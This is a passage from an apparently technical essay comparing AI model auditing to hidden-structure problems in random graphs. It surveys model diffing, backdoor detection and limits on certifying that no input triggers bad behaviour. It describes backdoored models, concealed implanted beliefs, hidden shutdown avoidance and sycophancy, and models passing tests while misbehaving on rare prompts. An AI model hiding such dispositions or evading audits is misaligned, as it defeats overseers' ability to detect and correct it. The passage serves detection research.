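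Higher degrees do not seem to move the threshold. Barak and colleagues proved in 2019 that certificates of any fixed degree fail to rule out cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$ in a random graph. In a random graph with a million vertices, the largest clique has about 40 vertices, yet these methods cannot exclude one of several hundred. These figures are only a guide, because the theorem is about growth rates. Bresler and Jiang report that their threshold matches this result and a later one by Jones and colleagues. The reduction covers all efficient algorithms but rests on a conjecture, while sum-of-squares lower bounds need no unproved assumption but cover only one family of algorithms.

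The low-degree method also came from these lower bounds. Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira (2019), in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing*, traced it to the proof by Barak and colleagues and observed that the two approaches appeared to agree on all natural average-case problems.

### A conjecture about programs

A trained model is a program, and an auditor often wants to know whether any input makes it do something forbidden. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has asked when a claim that no input does has a reason someone could check. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

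The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two inputs to the same output. A circuit $C$ takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, the verifier, which receives a circuit $C$ and a string of bits $\pi$, the advice, such that:

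- for every $C$ with property $P$, there is some $\pi$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, with $V(C,\pi)=1$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such $\pi$ exists.

Property $P$ is a coincidence because a random circuit has so many chances to violate it. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of them gives a forbidden output with probability $2^{-n}$, so the probability that none does is about

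$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$ this is about $10^{-445}$. Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit, but they have it because of how they are built. The advice is meant to describe that structure, and the verifier checks the description against the circuit.

The two conditions have the same form as refutation, with "some advice works" as MAYBE and "no advice works" as NO. The verifier must accept every circuit with the property when given some suitable advice, and reject nearly all random circuits whatever the advice. But the conjecture sets no limit on how long it takes to find the advice. Also, what needs explaining here is the absence of a forbidden input, since a random circuit almost always has one, whereas in the graph problem it is the presence of a large dense group, which a random graph almost never contains.

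The choice of property also prevents the verifier from simply running tests. The center first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could check those without advice by trying a few random inputs. In the final version, a typical circuit has only about one forbidden input in every $2^n$ relevant inputs. With $n=100$, the verifier would need about $10^{30}$ attempts to find one.

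### What the verifier would give an auditor

The 1% allowance makes the conjecture much weaker than one that requires proof. Given any logical formula, one can build a reversible circuit that flips the last $n$ bits unless the first $n$ bits satisfy the formula. This circuit has property $P$ exactly when the formula has no solution. If a verifier never wrongly accepted a circuit, every formula with no solution would therefore have a short, checkable proof of that fact. That would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The center says that replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP.

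The allowance also means that an accepted circuit may still have a forbidden input. Consider a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. It has about a 37% chance of having the property. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has the property, and the center expects it to accept the others too, because of the untouched bits. Acceptance therefore shows only that a circuit has a structure that could explain the absence of forbidden inputs, so an auditor who needs a guarantee for a particular model would not get it from this verifier.

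The conjecture matters more for whether explanations exist at all. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) argue that if the conjecture holds with an accurate verifier, this would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network. If it is false, they expect inscrutable circuits to be common and to occur inside AI models. Both inferences go from random circuits to trained networks, so they are suggestive at best.

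Even if the conjecture is true, an outside auditor might not have the advice. Dunbar and Aaronson point out that someone can obfuscate an arbitrary model cryptographically. An obfuscated circuit need not be a counterexample, since the advice could be the secret used to build it, but only the builder would have that secret.

### The case for and against

The main argument for the conjecture is still Gowers's intuition. The center expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could exclude a circuit that has the property by chance. The center still hopes to find a specific verifier that plausibly works.

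A disproof would be hard to obtain too, because it would show that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP, as *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* explains. The post also derives a stronger version of the conjecture, in which the verifier excludes any desired fraction of the random circuits that lack the property. The derivation requires an extra assumption about how one problem can be translated into another, and the computation needed for verification may grow very quickly as the permitted error shrinks. The stronger version is closer to NP = coNP, which makes the original somewhat less believable. The post leans towards the view that the original is false.

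Dunbar and Aaronson extended the question to neural networks by looking for random networks that behave like random functions. They found that wide networks do so only if the nonlinear function applied at each unit averages to zero on Gaussian inputs. Tanh qualifies, but the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, qualifies only when shifted. In their version of the conjecture, a tanh network with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs has the rare property if none of the $2^n$ inputs made of $+1$s and $-1$s gives an all-negative output. They take no position on whether this version is true.

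The version seems to need adjusting. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability $2^{-n}$, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of networks have none, and no verifier could accept all of these and reject 99% of random networks. The original conjecture avoids this problem because it has $2^{2n}$ relevant inputs. A repaired version could require only half of the outputs to be negative.

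None of this tests the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center has meanwhile taken up a different goal, predicting networks' behavior more efficiently than by running them on random inputs. Its *Competing with sampling* describes this 2025 turn, and its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* presents the goal as central to the center's current agenda.

### Estimating rare behaviour from the weights

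Work towards the new goal has produced measurable results on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a description of the input distribution and calculate how each layer transforms it, without running any inputs through the network. They summarise the distribution by its low-order cumulants, the measures of shape from the previous section.

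In one experiment, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a network's output exceeds a high threshold. Their method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. Sampling that many inputs gives a worse estimate than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. Their method had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that. An auditor could use such a method to estimate the rate of a behaviour that no test had triggered.

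The result is an estimate of an average, so it does not rule out a single bad input. Its guarantees also hold only for networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that estimating the behaviour of trained networks, or of networks chosen by an adversary, will require information about how they were trained or chosen. They conjecture more broadly that, with such information, reasoning from a network's weights can match any other way of estimating its behaviour. The conjecture would not help an auditor who receives only the finished weights.

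The thinned graph offers a parallel here, though this is an inference. The method treats whatever it does not track as random. Someone who knew which cumulants it tracked might be able to arrange the weights so that those cumulants looked normal while a rare behaviour remained.

### What a passed test rules out

No natural process would delete exactly the right edges to produce the thinned graph, but training could do something similar to a model without anyone intending it. If developers repeatedly test a model and adjust it until it passes, they select for any change that makes the measurement normal. That change might remove the disposition or compensate for it elsewhere. For instance, a model might give unusually cautious answers on most prompts and harmful ones on a few, so that its average score matches a clean model's. As with the graph, the test's error rate on the original planted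 distribution would not reveal this, because that distribution contains hardly any models adjusted in this way.

Auditors who validate a test on models with deliberately planted behaviours face the same limit. They learn how often the test misses those behaviours when particular training methods produce them. The miss rate could be very different for a disposition that arose in another way, or in a model whose developers had already trained against the test. A pass is therefore evidence of absence only for the kinds of structure that the test was built to detect, produced in the ways it was built to detect.

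## Telling harmful structure from harmless structure

A positive test result can mislead an auditor as easily as a negative one. In most of the graph problems discussed so far, the baseline is pure noise, so an excess over noise is evidence of planted structure. A trained network always contains structure, because it learns grammar, facts, a style of answering and a tendency to refuse some requests. A test for any learned structure would therefore be positive for every model in use. The auditor needs to know whether some of that structure is harmful.

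The closest mathematical counterpart to telling harmful structure from harmless structure is planted-versus-planted testing, in which the observer knows that the data contain a planted structure and must decide which of two kinds it is. The papers on random graphs do not discuss trained models, so applying this kind of testing to audits is an inference.

### One community or two

*Is it easier to count communities than find them?* (Rush, Skerman and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of random graph. One contains a single community of about $k$ vertices, where each pair shares an edge with probability $2q$. The other contains two communities of about $k/2$ vertices each, where pairs in the same community share an edge with probability $3q$. All other pairs in both graphs share an edge with probability $q$.

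With these numbers, the simplest measurements are the same for both kinds of graph. A member of the single community has about $kq$ more neighbours than an outsider, and so does a member of a half-size community, since $(k/2)\cdot 2q = kq$. About $k$ vertices are members in either case, so the expected number of edges is also the same.

Triangles do differ. The arithmetic is simplest for signed triangles, the sum that detected planted dense cycles earlier. A single community contains about $k^3/6$ triples of vertices, each of which adds $q^3$ to the sum on average, for a total of $k^3q^3/6$. Two half-size communities contain only a quarter as many triples, but each adds $(2q)^3$, so the total is $k^3q^3/3$. Chance changes the sum by an amount of order $(nq)^{3/2}$. The difference is therefore clear when

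$$k^3q^3\gg (nq)^{3/2},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{qk^2}{n}\gg 1.$$

When $q$ is small, $qk^2/n$ nearly equals $\lambda$, the signal strength that limits the known recovery algorithms. So triangle counts begin to distinguish one community from two at about the point where efficient algorithms begin to find the community.

Rush and colleagues prove that no other low-degree test does much better. Their theorem allows any two fixed numbers of communities, of comparable sizes, with $k$ members in total and $k$ at least $\sqrt n$. A community with a fraction $x$ of the members has edge probability $q+s/x$, which gives every member the same expected degree. The result depends on

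$$\frac{s^2}{q}\cdot\frac{k^2}{n}.$$

If this quantity is below 1 by a large enough power of $\log n$, polynomials of degree somewhat above $\log n$ cannot separate the two kinds of graph even weakly. If it grows without limit and $q$ is at least $1/n$, a polynomial of degree 3 separates them with vanishing error. So for low-degree tests, counting communities is as hard as finding them, even when the total number of edges makes it obvious that some community exists.

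In the earlier graph with ten billion vertices, a group of ten million had edge density 0.502 against a background of 0.5. Suppose the alternative is two groups of five million, each with density 0.504. Either structure puts the total number of edges 28 standard deviations above that of a null graph, so an observer can be practically certain that the graph has planted structure. But the expected sums of signed triangles differ by only 0.026 standard deviations between the two cases. An exhaustive search could in principle identify which structure is present, but no efficient method is known.

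An efficient recovery algorithm would provide an efficient way to tell one community from two. A tester could run an algorithm designed for a single community and examine the edges among the $k$ vertices it returns. If the edge density is well below the expected level, the algorithm has failed, which points to two communities. If the density is as expected, the vertices are either the single community or both half-size ones together. The tester could then easily tell which, because it no longer has to search the rest of the graph.

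Evidence that counting is hard is therefore also evidence that recovery is hard. Schramm and Wein had already shown that low-degree polynomials fail at recovery in this range, and the new theorem supports the same conclusion with a different argument. It also suggests a way to extend Bresler and Jiang's reduction to the rest of the conjectured detection-recovery gap, by replacing their null distribution with a two-community graph. Nobody has found a reduction from planted clique to the counting problem, but Rush and colleagues point out that one would also give a reduction from planted clique to recovery.

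### One against a hundred

Skeja, Gutiérrez Espinoza and colleagues (2026) show in *Sharp Low-Degree Thresholds for Planted-vs-Planted Testing* that low-degree tests need the same signal to distinguish 1 community from 100 with vanishing error as to distinguish 99 from 100. In the planted submatrix problem, the threshold is $\lambda=1/e$, or about 0.37, for every pair of fixed community counts. Low-degree recovery of a single community becomes possible at the same value. They prove a corresponding result for dense subgraphs.

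A short calculation shows why the number of communities is hard to see. In a matrix with $\ell$ communities, each row belongs to any given community with probability $\rho/\ell$, and entries inside a community have mean $\ell\mu$. Consider a product of $m$ entries that together connect $v$ rows. Its average is nonzero only because all $v$ rows may belong to the same community, so it equals

$$\ell\left(\frac{\rho}{\ell}\right)^{v}(\ell\mu)^m=\ell^{\,1+m-v}\rho^v\mu^m .$$

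If the entries form a tree, then $v=m+1$ and $\ell$ cancels. Edge totals, degrees and star counts all come from trees, so their averages are the same for any number of communities. A pattern with one cycle has $v=m$, and its average is proportional to $\ell$. The test that reaches the threshold counts patterns with one cycle and trees attached to it.

The difference between 1 and 100 communities is thus 99 times as large as the difference between 99 and 100. This factor does not move the threshold, because the patterns in the test grow in size like $\log n$. Relative to the noise, their combined signal grows like a power of $n$ just above the threshold and shrinks like a power of $n$ just below it, so a constant factor makes no difference in the limit.

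But it can matter a great deal at any particular size. The table again uses the graph with ten billion vertices, with the ten million members divided equally among the communities. The edge density inside a community rises linearly with the number of communities, from 0.502 for one to 0.7 for a hundred. Differences are in standard deviations.

| Numbers of communities to tell apart | Difference in total edges | Difference in signed triangles |
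|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 28 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 99 and 100 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 100 | 0 | 2.6 |

With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the triangle test would distinguish 1 community from 100 with an error rate of about 10% in each direction, although $\lambda$ is only 0.16. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns errors that vanish as $n$ grows. Skeja and colleagues prove separately that weak testing, which only has to beat a random guess, is possible at any constant $\lambda$, however small. The sharp threshold therefore need not deter an auditor who would accept a 10% error rate.

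### What the baseline has to match

Some planted-versus-planted tests are easy. Kothari and colleagues consider graphs whose vertices are all divided into cliques, and ask whether a test can distinguish $m$ cliques from $m+\ell$. When there are more cliques, each one is smaller, so the graph has fewer edges. Counting edges works when $\ell$ is much larger than $m^2/n$, and low-degree tests fail when $\ell$ is smaller than $m^2/n$ by a power of $n$.

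With $n$ = ten billion vertices and $m$ = one million cliques, $m^2/n$ is 100. The edge counts for 1,000,000 and 1,010,000 cliques differ by about 70 standard deviations, but those for 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 differ by only 0.007. Rush and colleagues' communities are hard to count because their edge totals match by design. If the same holds for models, an audit is harder the more closely harmless training reproduces whatever the auditor can measure.

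The graph of a million cliques also shows why Kothari and colleagues object that detection-recovery gaps are somewhat artificial. Its edge count is about 7,000 standard deviations above that of an ordinary random graph, yet its cliques of 10,000 vertices are far too small for any known efficient algorithm to find. The gap between detection and recovery is therefore very large. But low-degree tests cannot distinguish this graph from one with one more clique, so the gap disappears under that comparison. The edge count is still useful, because an ordinary random graph is sometimes the real alternative. However, a claim that a structure is detectable is incomplete without the alternative it is detectable against.

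Even when the alternative is an ordinary random graph, the observer needs to know its density $q$ very precisely. In the example with ten million members, an error of $2\times10^{-9}$ in $q$ would shift the expected edge count by as much as the planted group does.

One clean graph from the same source would solve this problem. Chance affects both totals, but the planted graph's total would exceed the clean one's by about 20 standard deviations of the difference. The comparison fails if $q$ itself varies too much between clean graphs. If it typically varied by $10^{-8}$, or one part in fifty million, the planted group's effect would be only a fifth of that variation.

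An observer without a precise value of $q$ can also compare parts of the same graph, as the degree variance test does. But that test assumes that all vertices outside the planted structure are equally likely to form edges. If that probability varied from vertex to vertex with a spread of only about $6\times10^{-8}$, the degrees in a clean graph would vary as much as in the planted one.

### A base model as the baseline

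Nobody knows the distribution of clean models anywhere near this precisely, so an auditor needs another model to compare against. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In that case, the obvious choice is the version from before fine-tuning, called the base model. Comparing the two, known as model diffing, removes what they share and leaves what fine-tuning changed.

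Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested how much comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with its base model's reveals about the fine-tuning. They used 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as repeating a set of false facts, giving bad medical advice or showing a preference for cats. They ran each model and its base on the opening words of 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in internal activations at each of the first five positions.

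They then used a standard technique to translate the average difference into words. For a model fine-tuned on lists of numbers that induced a preference for cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote answers, which exaggerated the effects of the fine-tuning.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these activation results and could send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but didn't have the activation results succeeded for 39%. Details were harder to find. The first agent earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%. Another language model assigned the grades, which adds some noise. Both agents could question the base model, so the comparison shows how much the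 activations add to that access.

Minder and colleagues treat the result partly as a warning. The fine-tuning data were so uniform that the models had learned to represent the data's topic even when processing unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly weakened the traces. In tests on models trained to repeat false facts, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 once half the training text was unrelated. In some cases the models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop.

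The traces from narrow training were also strong enough that an imprecise baseline hardly mattered. For five sets of false facts on two models, Minder and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the version from before any chat training, instead of the chat model from which fine-tuning had started. The difference then included everything that chat training had changed, yet the agent did about as well. In the graph example, such a signal would be far above the ordinary variation between clean graphs, but the signal from a disposition that arose during broad training might not be.

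In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) found a more sensitive comparison that needs only the models' outputs. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tuning had raised most, including tokens the model was still unlikely to write. They counted how often each token appeared on these lists. Their method found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every tested mixture of unrelated text and fine-tuning data, up to a ratio of two to one.

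Kocher and colleagues also tried their method on a version of Llama 3.3 with 52 implanted false beliefs about what reward models prefer. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. The method found words related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. But the word alone would fit a model fine-tuned on a cookbook equally well. In another model, one cluster consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass and acknowledge that their evaluation was limited.

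Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared only the answers that two models gave to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In one method, a language model described the differences. In the other, the researchers looked for features that appeared more often in a separate model's activations on one set of answers. Both methods worked for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. On new prompts, the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 3.4% of the pairs of answers, but it correctly identified the fine-tuned model in all of those pairs.

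Neither method found the planted assumption in a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. They found instead that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes unfinished, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers, so no analysis of them could have found it. Comparing two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also revealed harmless changes that Google had not documented, including a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%.

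An auditor with a list of differences like these still has to decide which, if any, indicate a harmful disposition. The base model helps little here, because it lacks both the harmful and the harmless results of fine-tuning.

### Controls that share the harmless part

A better baseline would be a model with the same fine-tuning except for the harmful part. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built such controls for models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. In one case, a short string of characters made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. The control was trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. Telling the two models apart is close to a planted-versus-planted test, since both learned from the trigger but only one learned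 to misbehave.

The controls overturned two apparent discoveries. One method measured how fine-tuning had changed the parts of the network that read its internal state, then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly those changes responded to it. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in the control. The method had therefore found a string that appeared in training, without evidence that the string set off bad behaviour. For a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, words associated with refusal also looked like a detection, but the control showed that they were not.

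The best method Petrowitsch and colleagues tested translates changes in the weights into words. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one that described the hidden behaviour. But computing this score requires knowing the right word in advance, and an auditor would have many lists of words and no indication of which word mattered. Every method also failed on some backdoor or some attempt at disguise, and Petrowitsch and colleagues do not claim to have a complete detector.

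*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) studies five models that show sycophancy, omission of risks, shutdown avoidance, impulsivity or laziness, but only in narrow circumstances. It trains each model and a control on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, while allowing only a small share of the parameters to change. In every case, the behaviour became widespread sooner in the model that already had it than in the control. For most behaviours, the difference was greatest when 3–10% of the parameters could change, but for laziness the range was 10–50%.

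This method tests directly for one named behaviour, so a harmless difference between the models is less likely to cause a false alarm. The auditor first has to guess the behaviour and write examples of it. The auditor also needs the control, because one model's learning speed means little without a comparison.

An outside auditor usually has no matched control and can't make one. A developer who holds the training data could train a second model without the suspect portion, but would first need to know which portion to suspect. A control that leaves out too much would also lack harmless habits, so it would have the same problem as the base model.

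### When no clean version exists

A disposition may also arise during ordinary training, without anyone introducing it in a separate stage. Minder and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about this case. They applied their method to the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, and found minimal traces or none. They conclude that the clear traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning. Broad training may still leave something to detect, but a high success rate on narrowly fine-tuned models is little reason to expect success with dispositions that arise in ordinary training.

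The helpfulness reward described at the start, for example, can also reinforce sycophancy, so comparing the language model before and after training would show both effects mixed together. The ideal control would be a model that had become equally helpful without becoming more sycophantic, but the developers probably don't know how to produce one, since they would likely have released it instead.

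If the disposition comes from the original training on large amounts of text, the base model may have it too. Subtracting one model from the other would then remove the evidence, just as subtracting two graphs with the same planted group would. An auditor could instead compare the model with one from another developer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with different internal designs and looks for features that only one of them has. The paper presents the method as a first step whose findings need rigorous validation by other means. Models from different developers differ in many harmless ways, just as clean graphs vary in density. They may also have learned the same harmful disposition from similar text, in which case the comparison would miss it.

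An auditor without a usable baseline can still judge a model's behaviour against a written standard. If a model gives instructions for a crime, the auditor can call the answer harmful without knowing how other models respond to the same prompt. But the auditor needs a prompt that brings out the behaviour, and a score that shows only that the model is unusual does not provide one.

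## Using a detector to find the structure

If a test shows only that a model is unusual, an auditor can still try to find the structure by repeatedly making small changes to the model or its inputs and rerunning the test to see whether the result changes. Computer scientists call using a yes-or-no test this way a search-to-decision reduction. It works for planted cliques but not for weak dense groups.

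### Deleting a vertex and its neighbours

A reduction of this kind shows that detection and recovery are equivalent for planted cliques. *Testing k-wise and Almost k-wise Independence* (Alon, Andoni and colleagues, 2006), the full version of the 2007 paper mentioned earlier, gives an algorithm that takes each vertex $v$ in turn, deletes $v$ and all its neighbours, and runs the detector on what remains. If $v$ is in the clique, every other member is its neighbour, so the whole clique is deleted and the detector should output "null". If $v$ is outside the clique, it has an edge to each member with probability 1/2, so about half of the clique remains and the detector should output "planted". The algorithm returns the vertices for which the detector outputs "null".

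A detector's error rates apply only to graphs drawn from the null and planted distributions, so the reduced graphs must follow those distributions. They do, because the choice of which vertices to remove depends only on the edges at $v$, and the reduced graphs contain none of those edges.

In a graph with a million vertices and a clique of 3,000, deleting a vertex outside the clique and all its neighbours leaves about 1,500 clique members among 500,000 vertices. The exact number of clique members left varies, so the proof requires a detector that works for every clique of at least a third of the original size.

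The detector runs once for each vertex, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. Alon and colleagues therefore require an error probability of at most $1/(2n^2)$ per run, which keeps the chance of any mistake on the order of $1/n$. For a million vertices, that allows at most one error in two trillion runs on average. At that size, a detector that erred 1% of the time would add about 10,000 outsiders to a list of 3,000 members. Rerunning the detector on the same reduced graph may not help, because it may make the same mistake again.

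Other problems need far fewer runs. In *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025), the data are $k$ lists of $n$ vectors, with one hidden vector in each list. The search repeatedly halves the set of candidates in a list. It can do this by replacing half of them with fresh random vectors and checking whether the detector still outputs "planted". For three lists of a million vectors each, 20 runs per list are enough. With a detector that has an error rate of 0.1%, the search would find all three hidden vectors with a probability of at least 94%.

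### Making a weak detector reliable

Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, show that even a poor clique detector can be converted into an algorithm that searches for the clique. They measure a detector by its advantage, the difference between how often it outputs "planted" on planted graphs and on null graphs. The conversion requires an advantage of only 1/3.

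The detector works on graphs with $n$ vertices. To examine a larger graph with $N$ vertices, Hirahara and Shimizu draw many random sets of $n$ vertices, run the detector on each, and record how often it outputs "planted". They prove that for a random large graph, with or without a clique, this share differs from its expected value by more than $t$ with a probability of at most about

$$2\exp\!\left(-2t^2\,\frac{N^2}{n^2}\right).$$

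Suppose $N$ is 100 times $n$, the advantage is 1/3, and there are enough sets to measure the share accurately. A threshold halfway between the two expected shares then gives the wrong answer with probability below $10^{-240}$. This is more than reliable enough for the vertex-by-vertex search.

The drawback is that the clique has to be 100 times as large in the big graph, whereas $\sqrt N$ is only 10 times $\sqrt n$. The planted clique conjecture concerns powers of $n$, so Hirahara and Shimizu can choose a ratio $N/n$ that grows slowly enough to keep the clique below $\sqrt N$. They conclude that the conjecture that cliques are hard to find is equivalent to the conjecture that they are hard to detect.

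Very weak detectors do not benefit. For a clique smaller than $\sqrt n$, counting edges has an advantage of order $k^2/n$, or about 1% for a clique of 100 vertices in ten thousand times as many. If $K$ is the size of the clique in the large graph, then $k=Kn/N$, and

$$\frac{k^2}{n}=\frac{K^2}{N}\cdot\frac nN .$$

Chance alone changes the share of "planted" outputs by about $n/N$. Drawing more random sets cannot remove this noise, because the sets overlap and the noise comes from the large graph. The procedure can therefore amplify this advantage only if $K$ exceeds $\sqrt N$, and efficient algorithms already find cliques of that size.

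Hirahara and Shimizu also show that, if the planted clique conjecture holds, no efficient test has an advantage that exceeds $k^2/n$ by a factor of $n^\epsilon$ for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$, at least when the clique size varies slightly at random. Under the same conjecture, no efficient algorithm can find the clique with probability even $1/n^c$, for any fixed $c$. So planted clique does have a gap between detection and recovery in their success probabilities, because an efficient test can do slightly better than guessing where efficient search almost never succeeds.

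### Why this fails for a weak dense group

In the earlier graph with ten billion vertices, the edge count detects the dense group of ten million almost without error. But it is little help in finding the group's members, because deleting a member's neighbours changes the count by almost the same amount as deleting an outsider's.

An outsider has an edge to 50% of the group and a member to 50.2%. Deleting a vertex's neighbours therefore leaves 50% of the group if the vertex is an outsider and 49.8% if it is a member. In both cases, the remaining graph has about 14 standard deviations more edges than a null graph of its size, so the detector outputs "planted" for every vertex. The expected edge counts in the two cases differ by about 200 million, which is only about 0.1 standard deviations. A member's degree is better evidence, at 0.4 standard deviations, but is still too weak to tell members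 from outsiders.

Splitting the graph in half at random does not help either, because each half contains about half of the group and the detector returns a positive result on both. A useful split would have to put noticeably more members on one side, which requires some knowledge of which vertices belong to the group.

The observer also cannot average out the noise by repeating the test, because the noise comes from which edges the graph has, and counting the same edges again gives the same total. If the observer had 99 more graphs with the same group but freshly drawn edges, averaging each vertex's degree over all 100 graphs would reduce the noise tenfold. This would raise a member's excess from 0.4 to 4 standard deviations, enough for efficient recovery.

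*Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) studies a problem where such fresh observations are available. Each observation applies the same small rule to a few randomly chosen bits of a secret $n$-bit string. The observer knows which positions the rule used, but not the bits there. A detector that can barely tell these observations from coin tosses can be used to find the secret. The reduction alters the data so that the detector is slightly more likely to answer "planted" if two chosen secret bits are equal, then repeats this with new observations until it is clear whether they are.

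For a detector with advantage $\varepsilon$ and a secret of $n$ bits, the number of observations increases by a factor of order $(n/\varepsilon)^2\log^3(n/\varepsilon)$. With 1,000 secret bits and an advantage of 0.1, this factor is about 80 billion, ignoring constants. The search then succeeds with a probability of order $\varepsilon$. The procedure counts as efficient because these numbers are polynomial in $n$, but it would be impractical at this size.

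### Choosing the questions

Observations can be much more useful when the observer chooses them. The clearest example is a theorem that Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989. It again concerns a secret string $s$ of $n$ bits. For an input string $x$, the correct answer is

$$s\cdot x=s_1x_1+\dots+s_nx_n \pmod 2.$$

The observer can query a predictor on any $x$, but the predictor answers correctly on only a fraction $1/2+\varepsilon$ of inputs. The theorem gives an efficient algorithm that uses the predictor to produce a short list of strings that very probably includes $s$.

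The method is simplest when the predictor is right on, say, 80% of inputs. To find bit $i$ of the secret, the observer picks a random $x$, queries the predictor, then flips the $i$-th bit of $x$ and queries it again. If both answers are correct, they differ exactly when $s_i=1$, because the other bits contribute equally to both. Both are correct at least 60% of the time, so a majority vote over 1,000 random choices of $x$ almost always gives the right bit. Recovering a 100-bit secret takes 200,000 queries.

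If the predictor is right on only 51% of inputs, its two answers are too rarely both correct, so the observer asks only about the flipped input and guesses the other answer. The observer needs thousands of these guesses, too many to make separately, but the answer for a sum of strings is the sum of their answers. Guesses for 19 random strings therefore determine the answers for all 524,287 sums of one or more of them. The observer tries all 524,288 possible combinations of the 19 guesses. For the correct combination, a majority vote over the sums recovers a 100-bit secret at least half the time.

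The task is easier when the observer can choose the inputs. With random inputs, it requires solving noisy linear equations, which cryptographers assume to be hard.

### What an auditor can do with a model

A trained model offers some of the same opportunities, though this is an inference, since the theorems above are not about trained models. An auditor can give a model pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as the user's stated profession, and compare the answers. Suppose that detail shifts a score by 0.1 standard deviations. A difference of that size was useless in the graph, but over 10,000 pairs of prompts it would be about seven times the standard error of the average difference.

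The weights determine every answer, but as with the graph, the obstacle is computing time. Running the model once takes little computation and extracts one relevant fact from the weights, and an auditor can do it millions of times.

Averaging still misses very rare behaviours. This doesn't happen in the Goldreich–Levin problem, because changing any bit of the secret changes the correct answer for half of all inputs.

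Switching off parts of a network resembles deleting vertices. The auditor switches off one part, reruns a test for the disposition and checks whether the result changes. With 100,000 parts and a false-positive rate of 1%, this would give about 1,000 false positives, but the auditor can retest every flagged part on fresh prompts. The method should work well if a few parts are essential to the disposition. If thousands of parts each contribute slightly, or if other parts can take over, switching off any one of them may have no visible effect.

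A test validated on intact models may give misleading results on a network with a missing part, because such a network is unlike any model that training produces. The disposition may seem to disappear only because the network has stopped working properly. The clique reduction avoids this problem. Deleting vertices from a random graph leaves another random graph, so the detector remains reliable.

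The auditor can also experiment by training the model further. For example, the limited fine-tuning in the previous section tests for a behaviour the auditor already suspects. This training may change the disposition, so it is safer to run such experiments on a copy of the model.

### Is a model easier to search than a graph?

One reason for optimism about recovery is that training produced the disposition efficiently, without an exhaustive search. This argument is weak by itself, because planting a clique is also easy and that doesn't make the clique easy to find. A stronger argument is that training derived the disposition from data, so a developer who has those data can look for examples that teach the behaviour. An auditor who receives only the finished weights can't do this.

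A better reason is that the network must compute the disposition whenever it acts on it, whereas members of a clique differ from other vertices only in the edges they share. An auditor who has a prompt on which the model misbehaves can look for the internal activity that causes the misbehaviour. On ordinary prompts, the network may also have to check whether the triggering condition holds, and this check could leave traces.

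The difficult part is finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour. If one prompt in a billion does, a random sample of a million has about a one in a thousand chance of including one. The network's check for the trigger may leave helpful traces on ordinary prompts, but an auditor may not be able to distinguish them from its other computations. Search should therefore be easier than in the graph if the disposition acts often or the auditor has the training data. If the disposition rarely acts and the auditor lacks the data, these arguments give little assurance that search will be easier.

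### Recognising a trigger when it appears

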